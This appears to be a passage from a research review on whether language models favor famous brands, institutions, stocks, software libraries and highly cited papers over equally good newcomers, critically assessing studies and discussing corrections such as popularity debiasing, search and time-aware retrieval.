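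They also point out that 29% of errors made with popular wrong answers disappeared when the wrong answers were obscure. Some answers will change whenever the options do, so this is evidence of an effect of fame only if fewer answers changed in the opposite direction. Averaged over the four sources, 16.4% of answers were wrong with popular alternatives and right with obscure ones, and the accuracy figures imply that 16.9% changed the opposite way. The changes therefore show no net effect of fame for the open models.

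A version in which the right answer is "None of the above" gives a cleaner comparison, because all three named options (the most popular candidate and the two least popular) are wrong. Models chose the popular name 34% of the time and the right answer 11%, which leaves about 27% for each obscure name. This is a modest preference for the popular name, which may also have been a little more plausible.

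### Dividing out popularity

Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, PopDebias, which treats a model's probability for each option as the product of a popularity effect and a belief about the answer. It multiplies each probability by

*w* = 1 − *b* × (the option's popularity ÷ the highest popularity among the options),

then rescales the results and moves them somewhat toward equal probabilities. The strength *b* depends on how popular the options are and how confident the model is. The researchers fit the rule for *b* on about a tenth of the questions, using the known right answers.

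In their worked example, a model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. The first option has the highest popularity score, 0.92, and the third has the lowest, 0.35. With *b* = 0.732, the first option's weight is 0.27 and the third's is 0.72. After the correction, the third option has the highest probability, 0.28, and the first has 0.23.

The correction helps in this example because the third option is right. But it uses only popularity and the model's own probabilities, so if the first option had been right, the same correction would have changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

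Average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 75.8% when all the wrong answers were more popular than the right one. This gain needs to be read with caution, because a rule that always picked the least popular option would score 100% on those questions without reading them, but 0% on questions where the right answer is the most popular. With PopDebias, accuracy didn't fall in the version meant to make the right answer the most popular, but rose by 2.5 points. That version includes some questions with random wrong answers, so it probably understates the risk of a drop.

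For institutions, a strong correction of this kind could easily overshoot. In a stable field where the better-known firm is usually the better one, dividing out popularity discards useful evidence. Anyone using the method should calibrate it on cases where the better-known option is the better one about as often as in the intended use. The method also needs the probability of each option, which many closed models don't provide. Warning models not to choose by fame is not an adequate substitute, since it changed the accuracy of four open models by between −4 and +3 points.

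### One real brand against nine invented ones

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested recommendations by giving models lists of ten skincare products with the same rating, price, number of reviews and active ingredient. One product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names that the researchers had screened to make sure the models didn't recognize them. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials. A model with no brand preference would pick it about 10% of the time.

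A perfect score shows that the preference is consistent, but not how strong it is. When nothing else distinguishes the products, even a slight preference can decide every trial. Chu and Hou therefore compared one real brand with one invented brand and gradually improved the invented one. The invented brand won 6% of the time with equal ratings and 64% with a rating 0.1 stars higher. A straight line between these two points puts the break-even lead at about 0.075 stars, though they tested no lead that small. A price discount of about 7% or 1.6 times as many reviews had the same effect.

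The models behind these averages differed widely. When the invented brand led by 0.1 stars, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92% of the time and Gemini 83%, but Claude only 22%. Claude's rate leveled off at about 42% and didn't reach 50% at any lead tested. In a separate test where the invented product had clearly better specifications, the three models combined chose the real brand only about 3% of the time.

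Chu and Hou also varied quality, list position and brand together. Quality explained 82.4% of the variation in rank, position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. Brand's share depends on how widely the researchers varied quality. Very good products ranked first and very bad ones near the bottom under any name. Among products of medium quality, the real brand ranked 1.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.6 for invented brands. A famous name can therefore have a large effect when the evidence of quality is unremarkable, even if its average effect is small.

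Tests with USB cables and AA batteries gave similar results. The real brands, Anker and Duracell, won every valid trial when the products had equal specifications. When the invented brands were rated 0.1 stars higher, they beat Anker 43% of the time and Duracell 67% of the time.

### What invented names leave open

An invented brand differs from a real newcomer because even a young company has some customers, reviews and press coverage. The regression can't place an invented name on its exposure scale either, because the ratio of mentions would require dividing by zero. The 670 trials therefore compare real brands with names that have no mentions, and don't show how the preference changes between, say, 1,000 mentions and 100,000.

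Another possible explanation is that the models avoided the unfamiliar names rather than favored the familiar one. Chu and Hou reject this because such small advantages overcame the preference, and because Anker was harder to beat than Duracell. Their argument rules out a strong, uniform penalty on unknown names, but not a weak one, which would also decide the outcome when everything else is equal. Comparing real brands that differ in fame would help distinguish these explanations, since the models would know all of them.

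A further problem is that a model may know more about a famous brand than the product description includes. Its training text may contain dermatologists' recommendations of CeraVe and years of customer reviews. A model that draws on these when recommending a product may be using sound evidence. Chu and Hou acknowledge that their experiments don't separate the effect of a name's frequency from the effect of what the model has learned about it. One way to separate them would be to train otherwise identical models on text with different numbers of neutral mentions of the same invented company.

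An older study, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?* (Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim, 2024), gives a reason to doubt that frequency explains everything. It found that GPT-4o and three open models tended to associate global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones. The pattern remained when the prompts replaced the names with "global brand" and "local brand." When GPT-4o was asked to choose a word to describe the brand, this change raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.39. The frequency of a brand's name can't produce a preference when the prompt contains no brand name, although the words "global" and "local" have associations of their own. But when the prompt named the user's country and gave both brands the same price, three of the four models usually recommended the local one.

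### Claims that outweigh a familiar name

Chu and Hou tested whether a claim of quality could overcome a famous name, as a small advantage in quality can. They kept the specifications equal and added marketing language to the invented brand's description. The most effective kind claimed expert support, such as dermatologists' involvement and a made-up clinical trial with 120 participants. With these claims, the invented brand won 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without any marketing language. In their data, the claims had the same effect as a lead of 0.17 stars.

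Claims that a product was popular with other customers won 51% of the time. Claims about limited supply, comparisons with more expensive products and warnings about the harm of going without won only 10–13% of the time. Stronger expert claims raised the win rate from 69% to 93% with GPT-4o-mini but lowered it from 55% to 9% with Claude.

The real brand's advantage depended on how many competitors claimed expert support. In a set of ten products, its share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20% when one invented brand made the claim, but recovered to 94% when all nine did. Invented brands that didn't make the claim when others did received no recommendations in 1,414 trials.

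These results mean that a test comparing institutes doesn't hold stated merit equal if only one description mentions an award or an outside evaluation. They also show that a model can pass over an incumbent for a bad reason, such as an unsupported claim on a young institute's website, so a win for the young institute doesn't necessarily mean the assessment was fairer.

### The same manuscript from different universities

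Peer review lets researchers test for bias toward institutions themselves, because they can change only the authors' affiliation on a manuscript. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports such an experiment with a language model acting as reviewer and editor. Manuscripts from less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores in all three fields studied. Showing the authors' identities also reduced recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, or about a quarter of the average rejection rate. After correction for testing many hypotheses, the editor-stage penalties remained statistically significant in all three fields, but the reviewer-stage penalties remained significant only in the physical sciences.

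Some reviews mention the affiliation. In the examples collected in *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often cited a lower-ranked university as a possible concern and never mentioned a higher-ranked one. QwQ-32B sometimes praised a highly ranked affiliation and gave the paper a higher rating. In a few cases, it mentioned the lower-ranked university and gave that university's paper the higher rating. These are selected examples, so they illustrate how an affiliation can enter a review but not how often it does.

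This evidence bears more directly on the question about institutions than the skincare results do, because changing the name changed the verdict on identical work. But a small elite college may have more prestige than a large state university despite fewer mentions. Testing pairs like these would help show whether models respond to how often a name appears in their training text or to its prestige.

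### Famous brands that models leave out

Language models can leave well-known brands out of open-ended recommendations. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models for up to five brands in each of five product categories, with search turned off. They repeated each request 40 times per model, producing 1,200 lists. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in every list of cordless drills, while Craftsman and Black+Decker never appeared. L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer were missing from every list of hiking jackets.

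A commercial survey's measure of how readily consumers think of a brand had little consistent relation to how prominently the models recommended it. Google searches for the brand together with the product were the strongest of five predictors, with a correlation of 0.63 with prominence across 82 brands. The volume of online conversation was the second strongest, while Wikipedia page views added almost nothing once the other measures were included.

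These findings don't contradict the results from controlled tests, because Malthouse and colleagues didn't hold merit equal. Professional drills may be better than cheaper ones. Nobody counted the brands' mentions in the training text either. Still, the findings suggest that total mentions may be the wrong measure of exposure for recommendations. L.L.Bean may be famous in general but appear less often than Patagonia in text about hiking jackets. For a university or policy institute, a tester could count the documents that mention both its name and the relevant field.

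The models could name the missing brands when the prompts were more specific. When Malthouse and colleagues described a typical customer's needs instead of just naming the product, Craftsman appeared in 35% of lists and L.L.Bean in 5%. When they used phrases from the brands' own marketing, the figures rose to 81% and 89%. An institution can also be missing from a general list because the request doesn't mention the specific needs it serves, so a tester should repeat the request with those needs before concluding that a model favors older institutes.

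## Reading the evidence from stock, software and citation advice

Most studies of the stocks, software libraries and papers that models recommend don't control for merit, so a tendency to recommend famous names can have causes other than how often those names appear in the training text. How much a study shows about incumbency bias depends on what it compares the model's choices with and on how else the famous options differ from the others.

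### Stocks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, tested how models decide when the evidence about a company is balanced. They chose 427 companies that had stayed in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, for five years. For each one, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented equal numbers of reasons to buy and to sell the stock, and each reason predicted a 5% rise or fall in its price. Six other models then chose to buy or sell, ten times per company, with the reasons in random order. The preference score for a company is

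|number of buys − number of sells| / 10.

The table gives the average scores for the largest and smallest quarters of the companies by market value.

| Model | Largest quarter | Smallest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the models prefer larger companies. But the score does not depend on the direction of the choice, so a model scores 1 whether it buys a stock ten times out of ten or sells it every time. A model that chose at random would score about 0.25 on average, because ten coin flips often split unevenly. DeepSeek made the same choice about 9.3 times in ten for the largest companies and 8.4 times in ten for the smallest. The table therefore shows that some models decide more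 consistently about larger companies, but showing that they favor those companies would require a separate count of buys.

Lee and colleagues compared each model's highest- and lowest-scoring size quarters. The gap was statistically significant for four models, but not for GPT-4.1 or Mistral. Picking the extremes after seeing the results makes chance differences more likely to look significant. With a standard correction for the six possible pairs of quarters, the gap would remain significant for three models. It would no longer be significant for Llama 4 Scout, which scored highest in the second-largest quarter and lowest in the third-largest.

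Lee and colleagues suggest that models have firmer views on large companies because the training text contains more about them. This explanation fits the earlier finding that models are more accurate about large companies' revenues, but the study doesn't test it. A firmer view could also be based on sound information. The sample provides little evidence about newcomers, since even its smallest companies are well known and the five-year rule excludes recent arrivals.

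A second part of the study comes closer to incumbency bias. Lee and colleagues gave each model evidence against its preference on the group of stocks where that preference was strongest. The models nearly always reversed their choice when given only opposing reasons, but did so much less often when also given a smaller number of supporting reasons. The models with the strongest initial preferences reversed their choices least often.

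In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), Zhi, Zhang and colleagues asked seven models for investment plans without restricting which stocks they could name. The prompts varied the user's budget, time frame, risk tolerance and other details. Qwen-Plus put 31.57% of the money it allocated to stocks into Apple. Microsoft was among the top three stocks by amount allocated for every model, and Apple was in the top two for every model except Llama 3.1 405B, which showed no preference for it.

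Prudence can justify favoring Apple somewhat, since large firms are less likely to fail and index funds also put more money into them, but it doesn't justify favoring Apple this much. Apple made up less than a tenth of the value of the US stock market at the time, so an index fund would have given it less than a third of the share that Qwen-Plus did. A prudent investor would also avoid putting nearly a third of a stock portfolio into one company.

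Some of the concentration comes from the short lists that models give. GPT-4o named an average of 3.54 stocks per answer, so a stock it named every time would make up 28% of its recommendations. Microsoft made up 23%, which means it appeared in about 83% of the answers. As with the equally good skincare products, a slight preference can put the same name in nearly every answer.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that models favor certain companies because the media cover them heavily, but they didn't measure coverage or training text. Their prompts could help test the prudence explanation. If models choose Apple because it seems safe, they should choose it less often when users say they accept more risk. If they choose it just as often, prudence is a poor explanation.

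### Software

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 Python programming tasks without naming a library, which is a package of ready-made code that a program can use. NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it.

It is easy to read too much into that number. A task counts if any response to it used NumPy, and each model responded three times. If the count pools all 24 responses to a task, needless use of NumPy in only 4% of them would produce about the same result. The main prompt also told the models to use an external library, although other wordings gave similar results. A reference solution is only one way to do a task, so it isn't always a mistake to use NumPy when the reference doesn't.

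Twist and colleagues also compared established libraries with alternatives that were gaining users faster. The first two rows of the table give the share of programming tasks in which each library appeared, and the last two give the share of responses in which it appeared when a model was asked to start a new project.

| Purpose | Established library | Use | Alternative | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
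| Data analysis | pandas (2010) | 58% | Polars (2020) | 0% |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% | Plotly (2013) | one task |
| Web servers | Flask (2010) | 88% | FastAPI (2018) | 9% |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% | Ray (2016) | 16% |

Twist and colleagues chose the alternatives by how fast they gained "stars," which users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects they like, so the table compares an older kind of popularity with a newer one and doesn't measure merit. Age doesn't explain all of the models' choices. Celery, another library for distributed computing, dates from 2009 and had more stars than Dask, but the models used it in only 0.4% of responses.

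People usually defend these choices by saying that mature libraries run more reliably. These libraries have had years of bug fixes, and models have seen many working examples of them. Twist and colleagues agree that using established libraries often leads to working code. A tester could check this by having a model write the same web server with Flask and with FastAPI, then running both. If the Flask version worked 95% of the time and the FastAPI version 80%, choosing Flask would be reasonable for someone who mainly needs working code. The preference would then come from the model's own skill with each library, even if FastAPI were the better library for experts.

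Reliability is a weaker defense when the familiar choice doesn't suit the task. Twist and colleagues asked the models to start five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was still the most common choice in 23 of the 40 model-project combinations (58%). No model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory.

This is harder to defend because the models often don't follow their own recommendations. When Twist and colleagues asked for a ranking of the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A model could recommend a suitable language and then write in Python anyway. Similarly, a model may name one supplier as the best but pick another when it carries out a purchase.

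The study doesn't establish that training-text frequency causes the preference for Python. Python didn't have the most contributors of any language on GitHub until 2024, so Twist and colleagues argue that an even sample of public code would produce a weaker preference. They suspect that model developers favor Python when they select training text or in later training, which would make the preference partly a result of those decisions.

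### When a model favors its own maker

A model may also favor an incumbent because the incumbent built the model. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 kinds of programming task that need an outside service, such as file storage or translation. Several large companies offer a service for each task. The study covered ten models with ties to Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba, and three models from companies whose services weren't among the options.

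For each model, Catal and colleagues calculated

excess = share of choices that go to the maker's services − average share that the three unaffiliated models give to those services.

Subtracting the second share removes the part of the preference that other models have too. If every model favors Amazon's storage service because it is famous, that preference cancels out. Six of the ten models still chose their maker's services significantly more often than the unaffiliated models did. The excess was largest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 18.8 percentage points. It was 12.2 points for Amazon's Nova Pro and 7.9 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't consistently reduce the effect.

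When the models worked as agents, using tools to write ten files for a project, the excess rose to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.8 for Nova Pro and 18.2 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for about 90% of its choices in later files whose tasks didn't depend on that service.

General fame can't easily explain a preference for a company's products that appears only in that company's own models. Frequency could still contribute, because a company may train its models on unusually large amounts of its own documentation. Later training could also teach a model to use its maker's products. Catal and colleagues measured only the models' choices, so their results don't separate these causes or show that any company intended the effect.

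A test for incumbency bias should therefore include models from several makers. Suppose a Google model chooses Google's translation service over an equally good one from a startup. If models from unrelated companies do the same, Google's fame is a plausible reason. If only Google's models do it, the problem is different, and balancing how often companies appear in the training text might not fix it.

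### Citations

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and checked them against scholarly databases. The median citation count of the confirmed references ranged from 359 to 1,132 across the models, while the median paper in these fields has 50 to 100 citations.

Much of this gap would appear even if the models were unbiased. The prompts asked for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so a model that followed them should have chosen highly cited work. The median paper in a field is also the wrong comparison, because people cite famous papers more often too. Suppose a field has 90 papers with 10 citations each and 10 papers with 1,000 each. The median paper has 10 citations, but 92% of all citations go to the papers with 1,000. Someone who cited as the field does would usually cite a paper with 100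 times the median number of citations.

Counting only confirmed references may widen the gap further. If a model reproduces the details of famous papers more accurately than those of obscure ones, its references to obscure papers will fail the check more often. Naser classed 58% of the unconfirmed references as probably real papers that had narrowly missed the threshold. The models also made up references more often when prompted for recent work, which suggests that they had learned less about it.

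Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a much better comparison. They took 1,746 language-processing papers from 2025 conferences, removed the sentences that contained citations, and had six models fill each gap with as many references as the original had. They then compared the models' choices with the human authors' citations. For some kinds of citation, the models' references were up to about 4.5 times as highly cited as the humans' choices.

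The gap was largest when the purpose of the citation was to support a claim. It was much smaller when the purpose was to disagree with earlier work or to make a comparison with a competing approach, and in those cases two models chose less-cited papers than people did. A general preference for famous names doesn't explain this difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that highly cited papers may appear more often in approving sentences in the training text, so the context in which a name appears could matter as well as how often it appears.

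In those critical sentences, the models also cited papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since people could cite papers that came out after the models' training cutoffs. But the pattern remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at cited work published before every model's cutoff.

Earlier experiments found the opposite age preference. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o generate references for 10,000 papers and found that it favored highly cited work. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2026), models in the experiments by Algaba and colleagues also favored more recent work.

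The two results may differ because citation habits differ between the fields. Papers in Liu's sample mostly cited work that was two or three years old. A model whose references average five years old would seem to favor older work there, but newer work in a field where people usually cite ten-year-old papers. Whether or not this explains the difference, a recent paper can quickly become one of the most cited in its field, so a famous paper need not be old. Institutions can also become famous quickly, so a tester who uses founding year instead of a count of mentions could miss a strong preference for a young but very famous company.

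### When the signs of fame are hidden

In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose citations when they can't see which papers are famous. They collected 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique, each with 50 to 500 citations. They kept the titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years, and hid the journals and citation counts. Each prompt showed a model 30 randomly chosen papers and let it cite at most ten.

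Each of the eleven models repeatedly cited the same papers. The most-cited tenth of papers received 23.3–30.2% of the citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had picked at random. Models from different companies also largely favored the same papers. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no such pattern. However, one of them did most of that part, and combining several people's choices may hide individual preferences.

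A model might still favor a paper because it recognized the abstract. To test this, the researchers had other models reword all the titles and abstracts. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed, so it wasn't relying on exact wording, though it could still have recognized the ideas. In a further experiment, models chose among papers that models had just written, which no training text could have contained. They still concentrated their citations on some papers but no longer agreed on which ones, so memory of the real papers may explain some of their earlier agreement.

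Alemohammad and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may have learned researchers' shared opinion of the real papers, or they may respond to similar features that make a paper look worth citing. The favorites tended to be about theory or core methods rather than applications. The second explanation could produce the same concentration even if mention counts had no effect.

This limits what a tester can learn by hiding institutions' names. A model might recognize a university from a description of its research, or prefer descriptions that resemble those of famous universities. So even if hiding the names doesn't change the model's choice, fame may still have influenced it. Swapping the names between the descriptions, as in the earlier test of suppliers, gives clearer evidence about the effect of the name itself.

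### AI developers and public institutions

None of these studies tests the cases of most interest, which are how models judge AI developers, universities, government agencies or political parties of equal merit but unequal fame, and how often they name an outdated AI system as the latest one. The results on stocks, software and citations give reasons to run such tests, but not enough evidence to predict the outcome.

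The closest evidence on universities is still the peer-review experiment in which the same manuscript received different scores under different affiliations. The closest evidence on AI developers is the study by Catal and colleagues, in which one of the 20 tasks requires code that sends requests to a language model. Choosing a service for that task is partly a choice among AI developers, but the listed options all come from large companies, so the task doesn't compare an incumbent with a newcomer.

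A direct test could describe an established AI developer and a newer one with the same benchmark results, prices and safety record, then swap their names. It should use models from both developers and from other developers, because a model might favor its maker. It should also check whether each model can identify the newer developer.

The correct answer to "What is this company's latest AI system?" changes over time, so the earlier test with and without a date cue applies. The most informative cases are systems released well before the model's cutoff, because when a model fails to name a later one, the reason is just that its training data didn't cover it well.

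Public institutions are harder to compare because an old and a new government agency rarely do the same job, but a tester could attribute the same report to each and ask the model how reliable it is. Political parties differ in policy as well as fame, so a model might rate the older party higher because of its positions. Attributing the same proposal to both parties would hold policy constant, though each party's record could still affect the model's answer. Testing several pairs of old and new parties with different politics would help show whether the preference follows fame or ideology.

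## Correcting with search and retrieved documents

Search can supply facts about a newcomer that a model never learned, but it doesn't necessarily remove a lean toward incumbents. A newcomer still has to get through four steps: the model writes one or more queries, a search engine finds documents, the system ranks them and keeps the best, and the model reads those before it answers.

Losses at search, ranking and recommendation multiply. Suppose search finds an incumbent's pages 90% of the time, ranking keeps them 80% of the time, and the model recommends the incumbent in 50% of the cases where it reads those pages. The incumbent then appears in 36% of answers. An equally good newcomer with rates of 30%, 50% and 40% appears in only 6%. The incumbent appears six times as often, although its advantage at the last step is only 1.25 to 1. Raising the newcomer's recommendation rate to match the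 incumbent's would increase its share of answers only to 7.5%, because most of its disadvantage comes from search failing to find its pages.

### Popular brands with search off and on

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, tested whether search makes models favor popular brands less. They wrote 80 shopping questions in Italian about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport, such as which motorbike insurance to choose, without naming any brands. In October 2026 they put each question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar with search off and on, ten times each, with and without a description of the buyer. The 19,200 answers mentioned 1,176 brands often enough to analyze.

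The measure of a brand's popularity was how often people in Italy searched for its name on Google. The main result was that brands with ten times the Google search volume had a share of mentions that was higher, on average, by 0.87 percentage points with search off and 0.89 with search on (95% confidence interval for the difference −0.03 to 0.07). With search on, brands in the most popular fifth were mentioned 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

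The table gives the slope with search off, then on. An asterisk marks changes that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Sector | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.71 → 1.52* | 2.95 → 3.25 | 0.06 → 0.97* |
| Fashion and beauty | 1.09 → 0.91 | 1.11 → 1.08 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| Sport | 1.41 → 1.10 | 1.38 → 1.38 | 0.79 → 0.45* |
| Travel | 0.70 → 0.54* | 1.04 → 1.06 | 0.21 → 0.31 |

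The average lean stayed steady, but individual results changed in both directions. Search strengthened the lean toward popular insurers in two engines, and weakened the lean in travel on GPT and in sport on Perplexity. With search off, Perplexity almost never named an insurer, so it had almost no lean in insurance to start with.

Gemini's results are weak evidence about the effect of search, because it searched in only 44% of the calls where search was available. The slope was 0.95 in the calls where it searched, compared with 1.34 with search off. But Gemini decided when to search, so the drop may reflect which questions it searched on.

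This part of the study didn't control for merit, and popular insurers may be better. It also left out brands that no engine named at least five times in their sector, which probably excluded many newcomers. The results therefore show that turning on search doesn't reliably spread mentions more evenly, but they don't show how much of the unevenness is unfair. Nobody has run the same comparison for universities or government agencies.

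### What the model writes into the query

GPT writes its first queries before it has seen any web page. Since the questions named no brands, any brand in those queries must come from the model's stored knowledge. In travel, 45% of the mentioned brands in the most popular fifth appeared in GPT's first round of searches, compared with 7% in the least popular fifth. In insurance, the figures were 8% and 1%. The other two sectors showed no significant difference. Monaco and colleagues couldn't check Gemini or Perplexity, which don't report their searches in order.

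*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of 158,099 answers to commercial questions, also found that ChatGPT adds brands it learned in training to its search queries. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Retrieval explained 32% of the variation in citations, while page properties explained 2.8%. A young company could therefore publish an excellent page that the model never reads because no query leads to it.

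An operator can have the model search for what the user needs before it searches for any name. For example, a first query for "research institutes studying groundwater law" gives a new institute a better chance than a query that already names three famous ones. If the operator has a list of candidates, the system can run the same query for each.

A more specific question can have a similar effect. Monaco and colleagues began some questions with a three-sentence description of the buyer, such as a parent who is buying a first insurance policy and wants to spend as little as possible. The slope, averaged over the conditions with and without search, was 0.98 without a description and 0.80 with the main one. It was 0.85 when they changed the buyer's attitude to price. When they instead changed the buyer's life stage or experience, it was 0.89, and the reduction was no longer significant. The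 descriptions also changed the search queries. In three of the four sectors, 86–96% of calls with a thrifty buyer included at least one query with a word about price, compared with 25–46% of calls without a description.

This fits the earlier finding that L.L.Bean and Craftsman appeared in recommendations once the prompt described a customer's needs. But it isn't a dependable correction. Only 12 of the 36 comparisons for individual engines and sectors were significant, though 11 of those showed a weaker lean. On GPT, the slope for insurance rose from 0.91 to 1.59 when the buyer was willing to pay more for quality.

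### What search finds

Search engines for AI models tend to return recent pages, which should help correct outdated facts. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the ages of the pages that three AI systems cited with those of Google's top results. The table shows the median age in days.

| System | Consumer electronics | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 148 |
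| GPT-4o | 80 | 162 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 | 217 |
| Google | 130 | 493 |

These figures cover only pages whose dates software could extract. The share of such pages ranged from 43% for Perplexity on cars to 93% for GPT-4o on electronics. If undated pages tend to be older, the true median ages are higher, especially for Google and Perplexity.

A recent page may also be about old institutions. A newspaper's ranking from last month may list the same ten universities as its ranking from 2015. A new page is usually better than an old one for finding out who runs a university, but its date is a much weaker sign of quality when the question is which university is best.

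Claude and Google also cite different kinds of sources. In a separate set of questions about electronics, 65% of the pages Claude cited came from independent media and review sites, and only 1% from social media and forums. For Google, the figures were 41% and 34%. An institute that people discuss on social media and forums but that journalists haven't covered yet would probably be easier to find through Google.

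The web can therefore reproduce the lean toward famous organizations even without the model's memory, because more sites write about them. In the audit by Monaco and colleagues, 95.5% of the brands that GPT mentioned after searching appeared by name in at least one returned page, as did 97.3% of Perplexity's. Answers based on similar queries also mentioned similar brands, even after the researchers removed brand names from the queries. These results don't prove that the pages caused the mentions, since GPT may have searched for a brand it was already going to recommend. But they make it hard to attribute the unchanged slope to stored knowledge alone.

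### Ranking by date can overshoot

Many systems use a language model to reorder search results before another model reads them. A preference for newer dates at this step could help a newcomer, but it could also rank better, older evidence lower.

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Each model ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search queries. The researchers then added an invented publication date to every passage, from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the lowest-ranked, and had the model rank the passages again.

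The average date of the top 50 passages moved forward by 0.3 to 1.25 years, depending on the model, and that of the top 10 moved forward by 0.8 to 4.8 years. One passage moved 95 places. Larger models generally changed their rankings less. The models were still far from sorting by date, which would have moved the average date of the top 50 forward by 50 years.

Some of this shift may not be recency bias. The newest dates started at the bottom, so even random reshuffling would have made the top of the list newer. Fang and colleagues don't report a run with the same date on every passage, which would have shown how much the order changes when the dates carry no information.

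A second test has the same weakness. Four of the models chose between pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated each model's preferred passage to 1980 and the other to 2025. The models switched their preference in 9–25% of pairs. A switch could only count in favor of the newer date, so these figures may overstate the effect.

Even so, the experiments suggest that a ranking system that favors new dates could place an incumbent that updates the date on an old page every week above a young institute whose best report is two years old. It could also rank a historical record too low when one is needed to answer the question.

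### Using the date the question is about

A safer approach is to compare each document's date with the period the question asks about. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, propose the score

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/τ).

Similarity measures how closely the document's meaning matches the query, on a scale from 0 to 1. Δ is the time between the document's date and the nearest edge of the period in question, or zero if the date falls inside it. τ sets how quickly the score falls as Δ grows, and α sets the weight given to similarity.

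Suppose α is 0.5, τ is one year, and the question is about the present. An article with a similarity of 0.90 that falls two years outside the period scores 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × e^(−2), or about 0.52. A current article with a similarity of 0.70 scores 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85, so it ranks higher. If the question is instead about events two years ago, the older article scores 0.95 and the current one about 0.42, so the older article ranks higher. A rule that always favored newer documents would wrongly rank the current article first in this second case.

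The weights limit how much timing can outweigh relevance. Liu and colleagues used α = 0.75 and τ = 180 days. With those settings, timing adds at most 0.25 to the score, enough to offset a similarity deficit of up to a third.

The formula underrates facts that stay true for a long time. One of the paper's test questions is who was the world's richest person on August 20, 2025. The answer is Elon Musk, who had regained that position 438 days earlier, on June 8, 2024. With τ at 180 days, the time part of that fact's score is 0.09. Larry Ellison took the lead on September 10, 2025, 21 days after the date in the question, so the time part of that fact's score is 0.89, although it wasn't true yet. A report that a director took office five years ago would also score almost zero for timing, even if the director is still there. For questions about officeholders, a system should look for the latest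 change on or before the date in question.

Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by retrieving several facts and arranging them in chronological order. Their system, Chronos, has the model extract the names and the period from the question. It retrieves facts with the time-aware score, adds earlier facts from the model's memory, and looks for missing ones. It then gives the model a timeline of all the events and a separate one for each person or organization, so the model can identify who held a position on a particular day.

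### Retrieval compared with changing the model

Liu and colleagues also compared retrieval with knowledge editing, which changes selected weights to replace individual facts, and fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the new facts. They tested the methods on 513 facts dated from January 2024 to October 2025, covering subjects such as political leaders, chief executives and mergers. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by Llama 3.1 8B, whose training cutoff was December 2023.

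| Method | Before 2024 | One date since 2024 | Several dates | Several subjects and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Editing with ROME | 11 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Editing with MEMIT | 25 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Editing with WISE | 47 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 35 | 71 | 4 | 10 |
| Plain retrieval | 11 | 80 | 40 | 17 |
| Chronos | 50 | 92 | 64 | 61 |

None of the editing methods improved answers about single dates. In one example, the model edited with WISE named Elon Musk as the richest person on all five dates, though Bernard Arnault or Jeff Bezos was correct for three of them. Fine-tuning taught the model many of the new facts, but the model then did worse on older ones and could rarely combine several dates.

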